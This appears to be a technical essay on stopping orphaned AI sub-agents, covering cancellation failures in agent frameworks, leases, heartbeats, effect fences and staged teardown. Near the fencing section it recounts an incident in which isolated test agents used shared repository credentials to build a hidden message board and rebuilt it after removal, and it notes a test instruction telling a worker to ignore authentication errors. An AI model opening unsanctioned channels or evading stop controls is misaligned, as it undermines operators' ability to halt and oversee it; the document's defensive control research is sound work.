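*Reincarnation* needs no clocks. If extermination fails, the machine declares a new epoch, a number included in every later message. Any machine that receives a message from a newer epoch aborts all the work it is doing for other machines. This removes the orphans but also a lot of healthy work. An orphan on an isolated machine can keep running until such a message arrives.

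In *gentle reincarnation*, a machine that learns of a new epoch first contacts the machines it is working for, then aborts only the work whose parent is gone or doesn't respond. It can't distinguish a dead parent from a live one that is cut off from the network, so some healthy work may still be lost. The checks also spread through the whole system, and Nelson warned that one failed three-machine call could eventually involve thousands or millions of machines.

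Nelson compared the remedies on a network of eight machines with eleven calls in progress. One machine crashes and stays down, leaving five of the calls orphaned. Reincarnation aborts all eleven calls, including five unrelated to the crash. Expiration and gentle reincarnation stop the five orphans and spare the five unrelated calls. Nelson preferred extermination, with a long expiration time as a fallback, but had not implemented any of the four remedies. *Rajdoot* (Panzieri and Shrivastava, 1988) later described a remote-call system that could detect and kill orphans, and reported its performance.

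Nelson also considered and rejected letting the orphans run to completion so that the restarted caller could adopt them and collect their results. The caller would have had to save its state before every call, which was too slow for calls that took between 149 and 800 microseconds. A sub-agent may work for minutes or hours, so saving a record first adds almost no time by comparison, while discarding its work can waste all the time it spent.

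### Three agents and a crashed laptop

Suppose a planner agent on a laptop starts a coder on server 1, the coder starts a tester on server 2, and then the laptop crashes. Server 2 also runs a sub-agent for somebody else.

If the laptop restarts and both servers respond, extermination is enough. The laptop finds server 1 on its stored list and sends it a command to abort the planner's work, and server 1 forwards the command to server 2. The remedies differ more when a machine is unavailable.

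| Remedy | Laptop restarts, but server 2 is cut off | Laptop never restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Extermination | The tester keeps running, and the laptop can't finish its recovery | Nobody sends the order |
| Expiration | The coder and tester stop at the time limit | The coder and tester stop at the time limit |
| Reincarnation | Once server 2 is back in contact and learns of the new epoch, it aborts the tester and the other user's sub-agent | Both orphans run until some other machine declares a new epoch |
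| Gentle reincarnation | Once server 2 is back in contact, it checks with the parents and aborts only the tester | Both run until some other machine declares a new epoch; the servers then get no reply from the laptop and abort them |

Expiration is the only reliable way to stop orphans whose root never comes back. This is common with agents, because people close laptops and forget what was running on them. Sub-agents on other machines therefore seem to need some kind of time limit. A fixed limit is hard to choose, because one long enough for an 85-hour run would also let an orphan run for 85 hours. Lampson proposed letting a process request more time from its ancestors, which is close to the renewable leases that some agent systems now use.

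OpenClaw uses a form of extermination on a single machine. Its *Codex process recovery* explains that OpenClaw writes the identities of a Codex process and its parent to a database before the process may start any work. After a hard stop, OpenClaw looks for registered orphans before it starts each new Codex process. As in Nelson's scheme, the record comes first because a harness that started the process and crashed before recording it would leave no evidence that the process existed.

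### Keeping children inside their parents

Nelson's remedies clean up after orphans. Structured concurrency is a programming rule intended to prevent them, by requiring a child's lifetime to lie inside its parent's. If the parent runs from time *s* to time *e*, and its child from *s′* to *e′*, the rule requires

s ≤ s′ ≤ e′ ≤ e

A parent may not finish until all its children have finished. If it fails or somebody stops it, it must stop its children and wait for them to end before ending itself. This rule applies at every level, so when the root ends, the whole tree has ended. Python, Kotlin and Swift have constructs that enforce this for tasks within a program.

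For agents, the harness would have to enforce this. When the model returns its final message, the harness would check for running sub-agents, shell commands and scheduled jobs, and either wait for them or stop them before closing the session. In the release-monitor example, closing the session at 11:00 would have removed the scheduled job and prevented the 13:00 rollback.

The rule fails when a parent crashes and can't wait for its children, so work on other machines still needs a time limit. The rule also lets a child that hangs or ignores the request to stop keep its parent open.

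One can also object to the rule itself, since a lot of background work is useful precisely because it continues after the window closes. The operator might have wanted the release watched until noon whether or not the window stayed open, and someone running a three-day experiment would not want it to stop because a laptop went to sleep.

The usual reply is that such work should have a different parent. If the work is to outlive the window, the user or harness should explicitly transfer it to an owner that will still be there. That owner needs a way to find the work, stop it and receive the result, and it needs an end condition. In the release-monitor example, the scheduler became the owner in practice but had no end condition. Adoption by process number 1 is even less of a transfer, because the new parent receives only the process.

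Prime Agent mostly avoids orphaned processes and sub-agents because its daemon owns every session, so closing the window doesn't end any parent. OpenClaw makes a narrower exception for commands deliberately started in the background, which keep running after their parent receives a stop request. This makes the choice explicit, but the commands still need an owner. If sending work to the background takes one keystroke, people and agents may do it routinely, and there may be too much background work for anyone to check.

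### What harnesses do after a restart

A harness can leave sub-agents running when the user disconnects, but the harness's own process will sometimes crash or need an update. The harness must then determine what to do with work that was in progress.

Hermes takes the simplest approach to orphaned sub-agents and discards their work. Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API*, which describes how plugins start sub-agents, says that after a process restart, plugins cannot reconnect to a sub-agent and Hermes never starts a replacement, so the plugin has to treat the work as interrupted. This avoids running anything twice, but it also loses finished results, which Hermes keeps only in the memory of the same process, for one hour.

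When Prime Agent recovers a session, the session keeps its identity, history and pending messages. Karten and colleagues note that Prime Agent does not restore external processes this way but recreates them from saved files or outside services. Recreating a process is safe only if the old one has stopped, and a session record isn't enough to confirm that.

OpenClaw has moved towards resuming more work. An earlier version of its *Sub-agents* guide says that after a restart, OpenClaw dropped old unfinished runs unless their sessions were marked as interrupted by the restart. It also lost any results still waiting for delivery. If the same sub-agent needed recovery repeatedly within a short time, OpenClaw stopped resuming it, so a sub-agent that kept getting stuck wasn't revived after every restart.

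The current version of OpenClaw saves undelivered results and automatically resumes interrupted sub-agents, provided it can verify who owned the work and the person who authorised it still has the necessary access. The sub-agent must also check any action whose outcome is uncertain before it continues. An interrupted command might have finished just before the crash, so repeating it could send a second email or make a second payment. An explicit stop is final, so a restart should not resume cancelled work.

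When these conditions fail, OpenClaw reports the interruption and keeps what it can for inspection. The parent may then start a replacement, but the guide tells it to confirm first that the old execution has stopped. For work that has effects outside the harness, this is a better default than discarding or resuming everything. However, it requires far more record-keeping, and the guide gives no failure rates to show how well it works.

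### The Australian report's controls

Reid and colleagues include orphaned sub-agents among the failures of authorisation in their framework, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The country's AI Safety Institute published it in August 2026. In the failure they describe, someone terminates a supervisor agent, but the sub-agents it launched keep running "invisibly and ungoverned". The concern extends beyond wasted memory, because unsupervised sub-agents may still hold permissions. They attribute the failure to gaps in how an organisation identifies its agents and manages their lifecycles, and suggest three controls.

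In *recursive shutdown*, a parent agent signals its sub-agents to stop when it is shut down. This resembles Nelson's extermination, except that the parent sends the signal as it shuts down. It works for an orderly stop but not for a crash, unless the harness keeps its own list of sub-agents and sends the signal for the parent.

A *time-bounded lifespan* makes an orphaned agent shut down automatically after a set period, like Nelson's expiration. The default matters because users may not set a limit themselves. In the setup described by the earlier OpenClaw guide, sub-agents had no time limit unless users set one.

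*Population and resource caps* limit how many sub-agents can run at once across a platform, how often they can call outside services, and how many resources they can use. Nelson's four remedies include nothing similar. A cap limits the damage orphans can do together, although it doesn't stop any particular one. It can also make orphans visible, because they take up places that new work needs.

A cap has this effect only if it covers the whole platform and counts orphans correctly. The earlier version of OpenClaw ran at most eight sub-agents at once across the platform, and by default a sub-agent could not start others. The current version has no platform-wide cap. By default, each session can have five active sub-agents and the tree can go five levels deep, which permits 3,905 ordinary sub-agents below a single session (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), although most computers would run out of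 memory long before that.

Counting runs is also difficult. If OpenClaw can't verify that an unfinished run still has an owner, it stops counting the run after two hours, or later if the run has a longer time limit. This keeps dead runs from permanently filling the available places. But it also excludes runs that are still alive somewhere without a verifiable owner, which are the kind of orphan the cap was meant to contain.

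## Cancellation: why a stop request may not stop the work

Recursive shutdown and Nelson's extermination both depend on cancellation, a request that running work stop. Cancellation requires four separate steps, and a long time can pass between the first and the last, though people tend to treat it as a single event.

Suppose the operator in the release-monitor example had been watching at 13:00 and tried to cancel the scheduled job just after it ordered the rollback.

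| Time | Event | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00:02 | The operator's console sends the cancellation | Nothing yet, since the message may be late or lost |
| 13:00:03 | The scheduler acknowledges it, and the console shows "cancelled" | The scheduler has received the request |
| 13:00:05 | The job's process exits | This process will send no more orders |
| 13:00:40 | The deployment system carries out the rollback, which had been in its queue since 13:00:01 | Nothing is left in the queue, so no further effect can occur |

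The operator cared about the fourth event, but the console reported the second.

*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) divides the same path into seven facts, from the decision to stop to the observed result. Evidence for one fact does not establish the next. The document is one researcher's proposal, not an internet standard. According to the proposal, a missing acknowledgement doesn't show that the request failed to arrive, because the reply may have been lost. Similarly, if a stop request has to reach five sub-agents, a receipt from one doesn't show that the other four received it.

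Delivering a stop request also takes time. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that contains faults among cooperating agents. At the busiest site in its main tests, the 99th-percentile delivery time for a control command reached 2.3 seconds, long enough for a program to send many requests.

### Asking and forcing

Cancellation is cooperative if a task has to check for a signal and end itself, and forcible if something outside the task, such as the operating system, ends it directly. Unix offers both. A program can catch the ordinary termination signal and save files and close connections before it exits, but it can't catch the kill signal. Cooperative cancellation fails if the task never checks for the signal. Killing a process is more reliable, but it may leave a file half written, and it can't take back requests the process has already sent.

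Typing "stop" into an agent's chat is usually the most cooperative cancellation method, because the message is only added to the context and the model must read it and comply. The harness normally passes the message on at the next turn of the loop, so a tool call that is already running continues in the meantime. Compaction may also remove a standing instruction, such as "delete nothing until I confirm", from the context.

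When the harness enforces a stop, it makes no more model calls and starts no more tools, so the stop doesn't depend on the model. But a tool that was already running when the user pressed the stop button may keep running.

### Effects that arrive after the stop

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what happens to such a tool in six open-source frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses. Each test was a tiny workflow of ordinary functions, with no language model, in which a tool added a line to a log to represent an external effect such as a sent email. Khan decided before running the tests to count a run as a failure if the line appeared in the log after the calling program had received notice that the run had been cancelled or had timed out. Each result was reproduced in at least three separate environments.

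All six frameworks failed a cancellation test. Whether a particular tool stopped depended on how the framework ran it.

Python's asyncio library runs many tasks on one thread by switching to another task whenever the current one has to wait. An asynchronous tool, defined with "async def", has marked points where it can wait. To cancel the tool, asyncio raises an exception at the point where it is waiting, and the code after that point normally doesn't run.

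An ordinary Python function has no such points and would block everything else on the thread while it ran, so frameworks often run it on a separate worker thread. Python has no safe way to interrupt a thread from outside. The framework can stop waiting for the thread and report a cancellation, but the function still runs to the end and sends the email.

JavaScript has a similar problem even with asynchronous code. A promise represents a result that will arrive later, and the language has no operation that interrupts one. A program can pass the tool an AbortSignal to request that it stop, but code that never checks the signal keeps running.

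| Framework and version | Cancelled tool on a worker thread | Cancelled asynchronous tool | Time limit expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Effect still occurs | Stops | Effect still occurs |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Effect still occurs | No result | Stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Effect still occurs | Stops | Effect still occurs |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Effect still occurs | Stops | Asynchronous tools stop; the SDK refuses to put a limit on others |
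| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Effect still occurs | No result | The caller waits past the limit, and the effect occurs |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Not applicable | Effect still occurs | Effect still occurs |

In several Python frameworks, the stop button may work only if the running tool was written as an async function, and an operator has no obvious way to tell whether it was. Even an async tool stops cleanly only if the cancellation comes early enough. If the tool has already sent a payment request and is waiting for the reply, cancelling it only ends the wait, and the payment can still go through.

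The timeout results vary more. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. The caller received a timeout, but the tool's action still took effect afterward. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, so the timeout neither stopped the tool nor let the caller continue sooner. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow its time limit to be set on ordinary functions. This is inconvenient for developers, but it is better than accepting a limit that the SDK can't enforce.

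Work that finishes after a timeout is a particular problem because many programs will already have retried it. If the original refund request and its retry both succeed, the customer gets two refunds.

Khan ranks these faults as less severe than failures of approval because the damage is usually confined to the action in progress. In all five frameworks that let a person approve an action before it happens, waiting for that approval did not reliably hold back the run's other actions.

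### Temporal and its heartbeats

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a platform that records the result of each step so that a program can continue after a crash. Developers often use such platforms for long-running work that must be reliable. In Temporal, a step with outside effects is called an activity.

When Khan cancelled a workflow during an activity on a worker thread, the activity's effect still occurred after the caller had seen the cancellation. When the same activity sent heartbeats, which are periodic signals that it is still running, it stopped before the effect occurred. Heartbeats are the only documented way for a running activity to receive a cancellation, so an activity that sends none never receives it. One that sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds could presumably keep working for about that long after the request.

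An activity that ran past its time limit also took effect after the caller had received the timeout. This behavior is consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative. Moving an agent to Temporal won't make its tools stoppable unless their developers add heartbeats.

### Actions that run twice

An operator may prefer to pause a run and resume it later. LangGraph and LangGraph.js resume by running the interrupted step again from its beginning. If the step sends an invoice and then pauses for approval, the customer receives a second invoice when the run resumes. In Khan's test, an effect placed before the pause happened twice.

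LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, so a careful developer can send the invoice after the pause or make it safe to send twice. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK passed the test because they keep the results of completed work. Temporal also passed, even when Khan shut down the process and made a new one replay the whole history.

Crashes can cause the same duplication. Khan found that LangGraph, in one of its modes for saving progress, writes two records in no guaranteed order. After a crash at the same point in the program, one machine repeated the step and its effects, while another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate effect, and three proposed code changes would guarantee the order. This kind of fault is hard to catch in testing because the developer's machine may be one that doesn't repeat the step.

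### Public reports and later releases

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports by other people that directly involved one of these faults. Six were about repeated work, five about runs with several pending approvals, and only two about cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow did not stop when it received the cancellation exception. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or timed out, which matches Khan's laboratory result. Some users were just asking how to stop a running agent.

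Thirteen reports confirm that these faults happen outside a laboratory, but they provide almost no evidence of how often. An action that takes effect after a cancellation looks like an ordinary successful action, so many users may never connect it with the cancellation.

There is less evidence about fixes. By July 2026, LangGraph's maintainers had repaired several faults in the handling of multiple approvals, but a request for a general solution was still open. For cancellation, AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) reports that version 1.25.0 of Microsoft's framework ends a command's whole process group. This helps with shell commands, but it probably doesn't fix the fault Khan measured in version 1.10.0, because Khan's tool ran on a thread inside the framework's own process, which has to stay alive. A full fix would probably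 require the frameworks to run ordinary functions in separate processes that they could kill. It is unclear whether newer releases of any of the six frameworks do this.

### What MCP and A2A promise

When an agent's tools run on someone else's server, a cancellation also has to go through a protocol. MCP, the standard for tool servers, has separate cancellation rules for ordinary requests and long jobs.

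Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation for an ordinary request should stop processing, free its resources and send no response. The server may ignore the cancellation if the work is already complete or can't be cancelled, and it doesn't have to tell the client. The client should ignore any late response, even though it may be the only sign that the action went ahead. The user interface should show that someone has requested a cancellation, the first of the four events.

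Over HTTP, the client cancels a request by closing the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A harness that crashes therefore usually cancels its open requests, which gives some protection against orphaned work. But a laptop that loses its Wi-Fi connection may also cancel work that the user still wants.

The Model Context Protocol has an extension for long jobs, and its *Tasks Extension* lists the design as final. The server immediately returns a task identifier, which the client uses to check progress. Under the protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task it knows about, but it does not have to stop the work. After the acknowledgement, the task may still be listed as working and may eventually be listed as completed.

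The client may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, but a harness that does this loses its easiest way of finding out what happened. It is safer to keep the task's identifier and check until the task reaches a final status. Even a "cancelled" status leaves some doubt about how much work was done, since a job that was sending a thousand emails may have sent 300 before it stopped.

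The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers tasks that one agent gives to another, possibly at a different company. Version 1.0 of its specification froze around March 2026, according to dates from the Agentic AI Foundation. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says that a client that cancels a task should expect no more updates about it, if the agent supports cancellation. The lack of updates doesn't show that the work has stopped. The client may also be unable to check, because A2A lets agents keep their plans and tools private. Zhu and Wang interpret the specification as guaranteeing an attempt to cancel, but not that all the underlying work has ended.

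These promises are weak because a server may have passed the job to a bank or a printing company that cannot stop it. If the protocols required every server to stop on request, they would either exclude such services or encourage false acknowledgements. Zhu and Wang also regard cooperative cancellation as necessary for remote work. The weak promise causes trouble mainly when a harness displays an acknowledgement as though the work had stopped.

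### A fence in front of every effect

If a harness can't stop a tool, it may still be able to keep the tool from changing anything. A fence checks requests at the point where they would have an external effect and refuses those from cancelled work. Khan built a fence called SoundGate, which runs as a separate program outside the agent framework.

Before a tool sends an email or makes a payment, a small piece of code around the tool submits the action to the gate. The submission identifies the run and the action and states whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

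1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action for this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release, so a worker thread left over from a cancelled run can keep computing, but the first rule blocks it when it tries to send its email. The second rule prevents an action from running twice on resume, provided both attempts use the same name for it, such as "Refund for order 1182". Using a new random number for each attempt would defeat the rule, and giving two different refunds the same name would block the second.

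With the gate in place, none of the failures Khan had measured caused an unwanted effect in any of the six frameworks. CrewAI's caller still waited past its deadline, because the gate blocks a tool's effects but doesn't stop the tool. Machine-checked proofs cover the decision rules. Khan also compared the proved model with the running program over 12 million random operations and found no differences. Along the way, the checking exposed two bugs that earlier tests had missed, one of which could release the same action twice.

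The gate adds little delay. On a workstation, one check took a median of 53 microseconds. If the gate saves each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash can't erase a cancellation, the median rises to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. Khan also tested the gate on 20 customer-service episodes from the τ-bench benchmark. Submitting and approving an action took a median of 1.1 milliseconds, in episodes that lasted about 37 seconds. The gate released all 20 legitimate changes, although 20 is too few to rule out an occasional wrong refusal.

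The larger problem arises when the gate fails. A tool that can't reach the gate must not act, so an outage blocks every external effect. This is probably the right choice for payments, but if an agent's job is to keep a service running, the outage could do more harm than a late action would.

A gate also can't recall an action it has released. If it releases a payment and the operator cancels a second later, the payment may still go through. Checking closer to the moment an action takes effect shortens the period in which this can happen. In the system that Zhan and colleagues built, a gateway checks each action again as it commits to it, while holding a lock that an incoming stop command also needs. If the stop gets the lock first, the gateway refuses the action; otherwise, the gateway has a record of the action. The operator can't use that record to undo the action, but can find out whether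 it happened.

Zhu and Wang tested what a fence adds when an effect is already scheduled when the stop arrives. The effect still went through in two runs that used only cancellation, and in one that withdrew the agent's authority but had no fence. It was rejected in two runs that both withdrew authority and used a fence, in one run after a restart, and in one where an outdated process attempted it. These were scripted tests without real service providers, so they show that the fence works as designed but not how it would perform in a live system.

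### Keeping every path behind the fence

Khan's results hold only if every action with an external effect goes through the gate. The code around each tool is only 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript, but a developer has to find every tool that needs it. Khan wrote a program that looks for tools without the code, though it can't check code inside third-party libraries.

Agents that can run shell commands are harder to control, because even if the email tool is behind the gate, the agent may be able to write a script that contacts the mail server directly. Khan configured Linux to block all network connections from the tools' processes except those to the gate. A tool that someone forgot to put behind the gate then fails with a visible error instead of acting unnoticed. Files, local sockets and shared memory need separate restrictions. In Khan's test, an uncontrolled tool could use all three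 routes without these restrictions and none with them.

The frameworks in the network tests followed scripted plans and needed no internet access. A coding agent that downloads packages and reads online documentation would need exceptions to the fence, and each exception could become a way around it.

All these mechanisms assume that the model does not work against being stopped. Zhan and colleagues make this explicit by excluding agents that adapt to evade their controls. They describe a July 2026 incident that shows why the assumption is risky. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used credentials for a shared package repository to set up a message board. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, which about 1,200 agents went on to use. The agents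 used legitimate credentials to open a channel that nobody had intended, which is the kind of behaviour a fence has to withstand. The incident is not clear evidence of a model resisting its own shutdown, because it was new agents that rebuilt the board.

### A staged teardown

When a whole tree of agents has to stop, the order of the steps matters. Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti proposed a five-phase sequence at an IEEE workshop in 2026, which AI in Testing Daily summarises as follows:

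1. revoke the tree;
2. cancel the root agent;
3. cancel its children;
4. fence storage against late writes;
5. obtain a receipt with evidence that the work has ended.

Putting revocation first should prevent agents from authorising new sub-agents during the shutdown. Cancelling the root before its children keeps it from starting replacements for the cancelled children.

The position of the fence is more debatable. Until the fourth phase, a write already under way may still go through, as the scheduled effect did in Zhu and Wang's run with withdrawn authority and no fence. Putting the fence first would prevent this, but it would also block writes that the cancelled agents need to clean up, such as releasing a reservation or deleting a partly uploaded file. One solution would be to fence ordinary writes immediately and allow a short list of clean-up actions under a separate permission.

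AI in Testing Daily also suggests a simple cancellation test. The tester has an agent start a write to a mock database with a three-second delay, cancels the run after one second, and watches the database and the process list for four seconds. If the cancellation works, no write appears and no child process remains. This test would catch the worker-thread fault that Khan found in five frameworks, but it would miss a queued message that another program picks up an hour later.

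## Time limits, leases and heartbeats

Cancellation works only if somebody decides to stop the work and the message reaches it. With a time limit, the work ends unless someone or something renews it, so it also stops if the operator's laptop crashes or the operator forgets about it. Nelson's expiration was an early example of such a limit.

If the network drops a request to stop, the work continues with nobody in charge, whereas losing a message that extends a time limit stops the work until somebody restarts it. A needless stop usually does less harm, and people notice it sooner because they are waiting for the result. The main exception is work that is dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a database, where stopping abruptly may do more harm than letting the work run ten minutes too long.

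### Four kinds of limit

A deadline is a clock time at which work ends, such as noon. A maximum lifetime is a duration counted from the start, such as three hours. An idle timeout ends work after a period without activity. A lease lapses after a set term unless somebody renews it, which they can do any number of times. The table applies each limit to the scheduled job in the release-monitor example, which should have ended when the operator shipped release 42 and closed the session at 11:00.

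| Limit | What must happen for work to continue | When the rollback job would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline of noon | The operator sets a later time | 12:00 |
| Maximum lifetime of three hours | Somebody starts a new run | 12:00 |
| Idle timeout of 30 minutes | The job stays active | Never, because it runs every ten minutes |
| Lease that the operator's session renews | The session keeps renewing it | Within about two minutes of 11:00 |

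All but the idle timeout would have prevented the 13:00 rollback. But with the deadline or the maximum lifetime, a traffic spike at 11:30 would still have triggered the rollback of release 42. If the operator had left the session open overnight, it would have kept renewing the lease, so a long job with a lease also needs a deadline or a maximum lifetime.

An idle timeout is weak protection against runaway work, since an agent in an endless loop is always active. It can also end an agent that is properly waiting for an answer. Cloudflare lets an agent avoid this by calling "keepAlive", which resets the idle timer while the agent works so that the platform doesn't shut it down in the middle of a task. But a worker that can extend its own time can also do so after its controller has gone, so a lease protects against orphans only if the controller has to renew it.

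Sub-agents need time limits that end no later than their parent's. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying an agent's identity to secure hardware, lets an agent pass on a narrower set of permissions, which must expire no later than its own.

### Short leases and unreliable clocks

Leases come from research on shared files. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed them in *Leases* so that workstations could keep local copies of files without using outdated ones. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, it can read its copy without asking the server, and the server cannot change the file unless the workstation agrees or the lease expires. If the workstation crashes, other users who want to change the file wait only until the lease expires.

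Short leases must be renewed often, but Gray and Cheriton found that the renewals add little traffic. They used file traffic recorded while programmers rebuilt a piece of software, and calculated that a ten-second lease would cut the traffic for checking copies to a tenth of its level without leases. Total server traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired. Agents make far fewer requests than a file system, so renewal traffic should rarely be a reason to give them long leases.

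Gray and Cheriton also worked out which clock errors are dangerous. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may treat a lease as over while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only make the holder renew too early. The holder should therefore count on less time than the server granted:

usable term = granted term − delivery delay − allowance for clock error

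If the result is negative, the holder has no usable time. The two clocks don't have to show the same time of day if the server sends the term as a duration, but they must run at nearly the same rate.

### How long work can outlast its controller

Suppose a controller sends a heartbeat every *h* seconds, and each heartbeat renews the worker's lease for *k* intervals. The worst moment for the controller to crash is just after it has sent one. The worker then has *kh* seconds of lease left. If its clock is slow, it may stop up to *ε* seconds late. It may also begin an operation just before the lease ends, and that operation may take up to *c* seconds. The longest time that work can continue is therefore

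*kh* + *ε* + *c*

With heartbeats every 30 seconds, three permitted misses, 2 seconds of clock error and a 20-second call, the limit is 90 + 2 + 20 = 112 seconds. If the controller crashes just before its next heartbeat is due, only about 60 seconds of the lease remain, so the limit is about 82 seconds. Both figures count the lease from when the controller sent the heartbeat. If the worker counts from when the heartbeat arrived, both limits increase by the delivery delay.

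The longest operation can add more time to the total than the heartbeats do. If the harness allows a tool call to run for 20 minutes, the total rises to 1,292 seconds, or more than 21 minutes. Sending heartbeats twice as often would save only 45 seconds, so it makes more sense to put a shorter limit on the call.

The formula assumes that the worker checks its lease immediately before each operation and that an operation has no effects after it ends. The second assumption is false for a call that puts a message in a queue.

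### When a healthy worker loses its lease

A shorter lease stops orphans sooner, but makes it more likely that a few lost heartbeats will stop a healthy worker. If the network loses each heartbeat independently with probability 1%, the chance that it loses a particular three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At one heartbeat every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, a worker would lose its lease this way about once a year. A company with 1,000 such workers could expect about three false expiries a day.

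In practice, lost heartbeats tend to cluster, because a failed router or an overloaded controller affects one heartbeat after another. Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but after each loss there is a 50% chance of losing the next one too. The probability of losing a particular three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%. That is 2,500 times higher than if losses were independent, and each worker would lose its lease several times a day. An outage on the controller's side that lasts longer than the lease would stop all 1,000 workers at once, and they would probably try to restart together.

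Allowing ten missed heartbeats instead of three would let workers keep running through an outage of almost five minutes, but it would raise the 112 seconds to 322. Sending each heartbeat over two separate networks avoids this trade-off, provided the networks don't share the part that fails.

### Live processes that do no work

Heartbeats can also travel from the worker to a monitoring program, which uses them to detect workers that have died. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a draft standard format for these reports. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, and the server marks the agent "unreachable" after 2.5 intervals of silence. This status does not itself stop the agent.

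A process can keep sending heartbeats while its work is stuck. This happens easily when a separate thread sends them, because that thread keeps running while the main loop waits for a tool call that will never return. Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend sending heartbeats from the main loop and including a counter that the agent increases after each step. If the counter stays the same for too long during an active task, the server marks the agent "stalled". A task waiting for human approval does not count as active.

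A long tool call can block heartbeats sent from the main loop. The draft permits intervals of at most five minutes, so an agent that only waits for a twenty-minute test run would become "unreachable" after 12.5 minutes. To avoid this, the harness would have to run the tests in the background and return to its loop between checks.

The counter also measures activity more than progress, since every model call or message increases it. While Ash and Flux kept answering each other, both of their counters would have risen. A better heartbeat would report a count of completed work, such as records processed or tests passed, and the controller could renew the lease only when the count had risen. This is harder to standardise, because someone must decide, for each task, what counts as completed work and how long it should take.

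### The paused worker

If a worker misses its heartbeats, the controller will often give the task to a replacement. But silence doesn't prove that the first worker has stopped. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes how this can corrupt a file even when the lease service works perfectly. In Kleppmann's example, the program pauses to reclaim unused memory. A laptop that goes to sleep can have the same effect on an agent:

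1. At 10:00:00, worker A receives a 90-second lease on a customer's file and reads it.
2. At 10:00:20, A has prepared a change and confirms that its lease is still valid. The laptop goes to sleep before A can write the change.
3. At 10:01:30, the lease expires, and the controller grants a new one to worker B.
4. At 10:02:00, B adds the customer's new address and saves the file.
5. At 10:05:00, the laptop wakes. A continues from where it stopped and saves its own version, which erases the new address.

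A did check its lease. A second check would make the fault less likely, but the laptop could also go to sleep between that check and the write. The 112-second limit fails here too, because the sleep let A begin an operation long after its lease had ended.

The remedy is to number the leases, usually with what are called fencing tokens, and have the file store check the numbers. Suppose A's lease is number 7 and B's is number 8. Each worker includes its number in every request, and the store rejects any number lower than the highest it has received. B's request raises the highest number to 8, so when A resumes and tries to write with number 7, the store rejects the write. Hazelcast provides locks that issue these tokens, and etcd, a store that programs use to coordinate, comes with a small demonstration of the fault and the remedy.

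B should present its number when it reads the file, not only when it writes. Otherwise, A could wake after B has read the file but before B has saved it. The store would not yet have received number 8, so it would accept A's change, and B would then overwrite that change.

The numbers must also never repeat, even after a crash. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) covers agents that replace themselves with new versions. If a system activates the new version in one step and retires the old one in another, a crash between the steps can leave both able to act. Zhu and Wang combine the steps into a single transaction and give every version a new number, including an old version restored from a backup. The design passed all 16 of their tests, which simulated crashes at different points.

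Most outside services don't compare lease numbers. An email provider, for example, will accept a message from either A or B, so the harness needs an effect fence, such as Khan's SoundGate, in front of the provider.

### Heartbeat-bound credentials

A service can also check whether a sub-agent's parent is still running. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes that the parent agent sign a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. The sub-agent has to attach a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service. The service checks the signature with a stored copy of the parent's public key and rejects any heartbeat that is too old by its own clock. It doesn't have to contact a central authority, so the check still works if the network connection to that authority fails.

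After a parent stops, its sub-agents can continue to authenticate for at most

maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

The default maximum age of a heartbeat is 30 seconds, but a sub-agent can take up to 40 seconds to lose access, even with accurate clocks, because each heartbeat records only the ten-second period in which the parent signed it. The longest time Deochake measured with these settings was 39.2 seconds. In a smaller test with three levels of agents, one sub-agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly longer than the calculated eight seconds.

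Deochake also tested the scheme with five workers running on GPT-4o-mini. After the parent stopped, workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeat-bound credentials, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, and the check refused all ten attempts. The limit doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, so it hardly matters that GPT-4o-mini is an old model.

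The main result, a 90-fold improvement, compares 40 seconds with the full hour of an ordinary token. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold. The limit also covers only authentication, so a 20-second call that begins in the last second still runs to its end, as in the 112-second example. If a sub-agent has used its access to set up a job with separate credentials, that job would also continue. Zhu and Wang likewise note that leases and short-lived credentials in general can close one route to an external effect and leave others open.

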